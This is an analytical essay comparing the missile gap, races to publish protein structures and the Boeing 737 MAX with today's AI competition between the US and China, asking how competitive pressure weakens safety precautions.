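In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States in about half an hour. American leaders feared that a large Soviet missile force could destroy their bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting about mass-producing missiles.

In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles in about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The agencies later disagreed in ways that matched their interests. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence, whose service would get many of the new American missiles, gave a high estimate. Army and Navy intelligence thought the Soviets had no more than a few.

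American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down and the flights ended. That August, the Corona satellite programme returned its first roll of film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

Analysts could settle the argument with photographs because the Soviet missile was so big that it needed large fixed launch pads and a railway to deliver it, so they could search along the railway lines. By September 1961 they had reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was 4, a small fraction of the American force.

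The correction didn't stop the American build-up. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Better information may come too late for a government to cancel a large programme it has already started.

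Both sides also took safety risks. In October 1960 Soviet engineers hurried to prepare a new missile for its first test and worked on it after loading the fuel. The missile exploded and killed at least 74 people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces. The United States kept some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all. In January 1961 one broke up over North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government weapons-safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

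### Whether talk of a US–China race can create one

If a mistaken belief helped drive the missile race, a mistaken belief about China could help drive an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of an AI race carries its own risks, apart from those of an actual race, such as giving developers a reason to cut corners. But they also thought the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI.

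Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles fit that description.

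Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither the United States nor China is as secretive about its technology, or controls it as tightly, as governments did in the nuclear race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it believed the chips would decide a race for world domination.

Others think the race is real. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to make an all-out effort once they understood what superintelligence could do. On this view, China's present aims offer little reassurance, because a government can change its aims faster than a rival can build a lead. Chinese companies show signs of such a change. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his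 company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to use a lead to negotiate international safety rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that he didn't make clear how this would work. He seemed to assume that China would neither attack first nor refuse the rules, and that an American monopoly wouldn't help a dictator at home.

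Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing would defeat its own purpose even if the other side were racing too. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, a state that saw that its rival was about to win would have a strong reason to go to war to stop it. The argument is weaker if leaders doubt that superintelligence is close. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely.

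The missile gap supports a moderate version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and acting on that fear probably made the Soviet build-up larger. But the fear didn't create the rivalry. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile first, and Khrushchev had lied about how many he had. Talk of an AI race with China could likewise intensify a competition that would exist anyway, particularly since American AI companies already compete with each other.

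Talk of a race can also directly weaken precautions, regardless of what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If a government rejects a common rule for this reason, its own companies are left racing each other without one.

Better intelligence may not correct a mistake about AI as it did with missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the models being trained inside it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI. They disagree about whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

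### Protein structures

Structural biology provides much better data than the historical cases, which can't show how often competition makes people careless. Thousands of structural biologists have raced each other, mainly for scientific credit, to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a protein into a crystal, record how it scatters X-rays, and fit a model of the protein to the result. Journals require them to upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public database, before publication.

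*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) measures how much credit the losers of scientific races got. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in which two or more teams each uploaded the same structure to a database before any of them published it. The database hides new structures until publication, so these teams had finished their work independently. Winners and losers were fairly similar in experience and reputation, and Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could measure.

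The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning papers, or 44 percent of the combined total. They were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the loss in citations came from this difference in journals.

Five years later, scientists on losing teams were about 6 percent less likely to be uploading structures, and their later work received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer for newcomers. Reputation also affected how citations were divided between winner and loser. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one received 65 percent of the citations, but an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, so the winner could receive fewer citations than the loser.

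These races were far from winner-takes-most, but the figures apply only to teams that had already finished. Teams beaten earlier took 1.4 years longer to upload their structures than teams beaten at the last moment, and often added new analysis to make up for losing.

Scientists believed that losing was much worse than it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them about a paper they had just submitted:

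| | What scientists expected | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a rival publishes first** | 27% | 3% |
| **Chance of still publishing after losing** | 67% | 85% |
| **Citations lost compared with the winner** | 59% | 21% |

A loss of 59 percent would leave the loser with 29 percent of the citations instead of 44 percent. Multiplying the chance of losing by the citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16 percent by the scientists' estimates and 0.6 percent in the data. This comparison is rough, but Hill and Stein still found that the scientists were pessimistic when the analysis included only the cases most like the one in the survey. People can race hard for a prize that is shared much more evenly than they think.

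In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein tested whether competition made research on protein structures faster and worse. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of these predictions, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

Promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to end up in a race. Scientists took two and a half months less to finish these structures after collecting the X-ray data, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The database calculates or checks the quality measures itself, so scientists can't inflate them. One measure is how much detail the X-ray data show, and another is how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside while fitting it.

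Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity, which could make promising ones harder to work on, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only 19 percent of these groups' structures led to a paper, compared with 83 percent of those from ordinary laboratories.

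The mapping groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. The quality of promising structures fell in both, but further in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate made ordinary laboratories finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate is convincing only if any hidden difficulty of promising proteins affected both kinds of scientist equally.

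The most direct comparison gives less clear evidence that racing lowers quality. Protein structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and most don't learn whether they have a rival until the end. When Hill and Stein instead estimated the effect of competition using the fact that human proteins attract more of it, they found that it lowered quality. This method assumes that human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason.

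In one experiment, researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that a rival team was probably working on the same thing, and told the others that a rival was unlikely. Those with a probable rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others, and their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was 3.4 percent lower. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields.

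The researchers planned to spend a third less time but skip few of the listed checks. This suggests that rushing may lower quality mostly by making each step less careful, which an outsider would find hard to see. But these were stated intentions, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists contacted completed the survey.

Other scientists and their funders paid for the rushed work. Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which cost more than it would have cost the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

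Both studies cover the period before AI changed the field. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with new engines that would use about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, and within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, entered service in 2017.

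Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

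In September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of its 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. The committee found that competition with the Airbus A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led the company to try to cut costs and keep to the schedule. It also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if 737 pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Avoiding that training made it cheaper for airlines to stay with Boeing than to switch to Airbus.

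The promise gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. According to the committee, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that describing it as a new function could lead to stricter certification and more training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong, and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. The official investigation links a particular rival to particular safety decisions more clearly than the evidence in any of the AI cases does.

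Competitive pressure does not fully explain the 737 MAX accidents. Airbus was in the same race and had no comparable accidents with the A320neo. Boeing had also built a two-sensor version of MCAS for a military tanker, and the repaired MAX compares two sensors as well, so a safer design was available to Boeing despite the time pressure.

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in 2019. These included Boeing's design and its assumptions about pilots, but also a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, missing maintenance records and poor coordination in the cockpit. Competition with Airbus wasn't on the list, but it may still have had an effect, because accident investigators look mainly for technical and operational causes.

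Regulators had rules that should have caught the problem. In 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the US Federal Aviation Administration didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The agency had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Late in development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's key certification engineers hadn't known of the change. A rule shared by all companies does little to protect people if the regulator depends on those companies to report the dangers of their own products.

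Boeing's haste also hurt Boeing. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months in the United States, and the grounding cost the company about $20 billion. Large losses deter a company from taking risks only if it foresees them, and Boeing either misjudged the danger or let separate departments make decisions without anyone assessing their combined risk.

### How the four races compare with AI

| Race | Prize | What rivals knew | How know-how spread | Precautions | Who bore the accidents |
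|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | Military power | The US overestimated Germany, then underestimated the Soviet Union | Spying and publication, within about four years | Physicists checked the worst danger, but nobody warned the test site's neighbours | Nearby residents, islanders and fishermen |
| **Missile gap** | Military power | The US greatly overestimated Soviet numbers | Mostly separate programmes | Rushed tests and armed bombers in the air | Mainly engineers and military crews |
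| **Protein structures** | Scientific credit, split about 56 to 44 | Little, and scientists overestimated the threat | Public on publication | Less careful work | Other scientists and their funders |
| **737 MAX** | Aircraft orders | Most products and orders were public | Airlines could buy engines from the same maker for both aircraft | Boeing played down a known danger | Passengers, crews and Boeing |
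| **AI** | Revenue and perhaps military power | Companies hide their best models | Within months, by many routes | More safeguards but weaker promises | Hacked organisations so far, possibly everyone |

Governments developed the atomic bomb in secret and without revenue from it, whereas AI companies sell each model while they work on the next. Sales fund the race and expose some faults early, but they also let rivals learn from the product. Physicists could calculate from known laws whether a bomb would ignite the air, but no similar calculation shows whether an AI model will stay under control.

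Unlike missiles, AI could help design better versions of itself. If it speeds up AI research, a mistake about a rival's position could become serious much faster than the missile gap did.

A poor protein structure does limited harm, and later scientists can correct it by repeating the experiment, whereas a worldwide catastrophe caused by releasing an AI system could not be undone. Scientists racing to determine protein structures also knew that their haste was unlikely to kill anyone, so they may have been more willing to hurry than AI developers who believe their product could kill people.

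The 737 MAX crashes hurt Boeing and benefited Airbus, whereas an AI disaster could harm every developer. Boeing also had to get the aircraft certified before it could carry passengers, while frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release.
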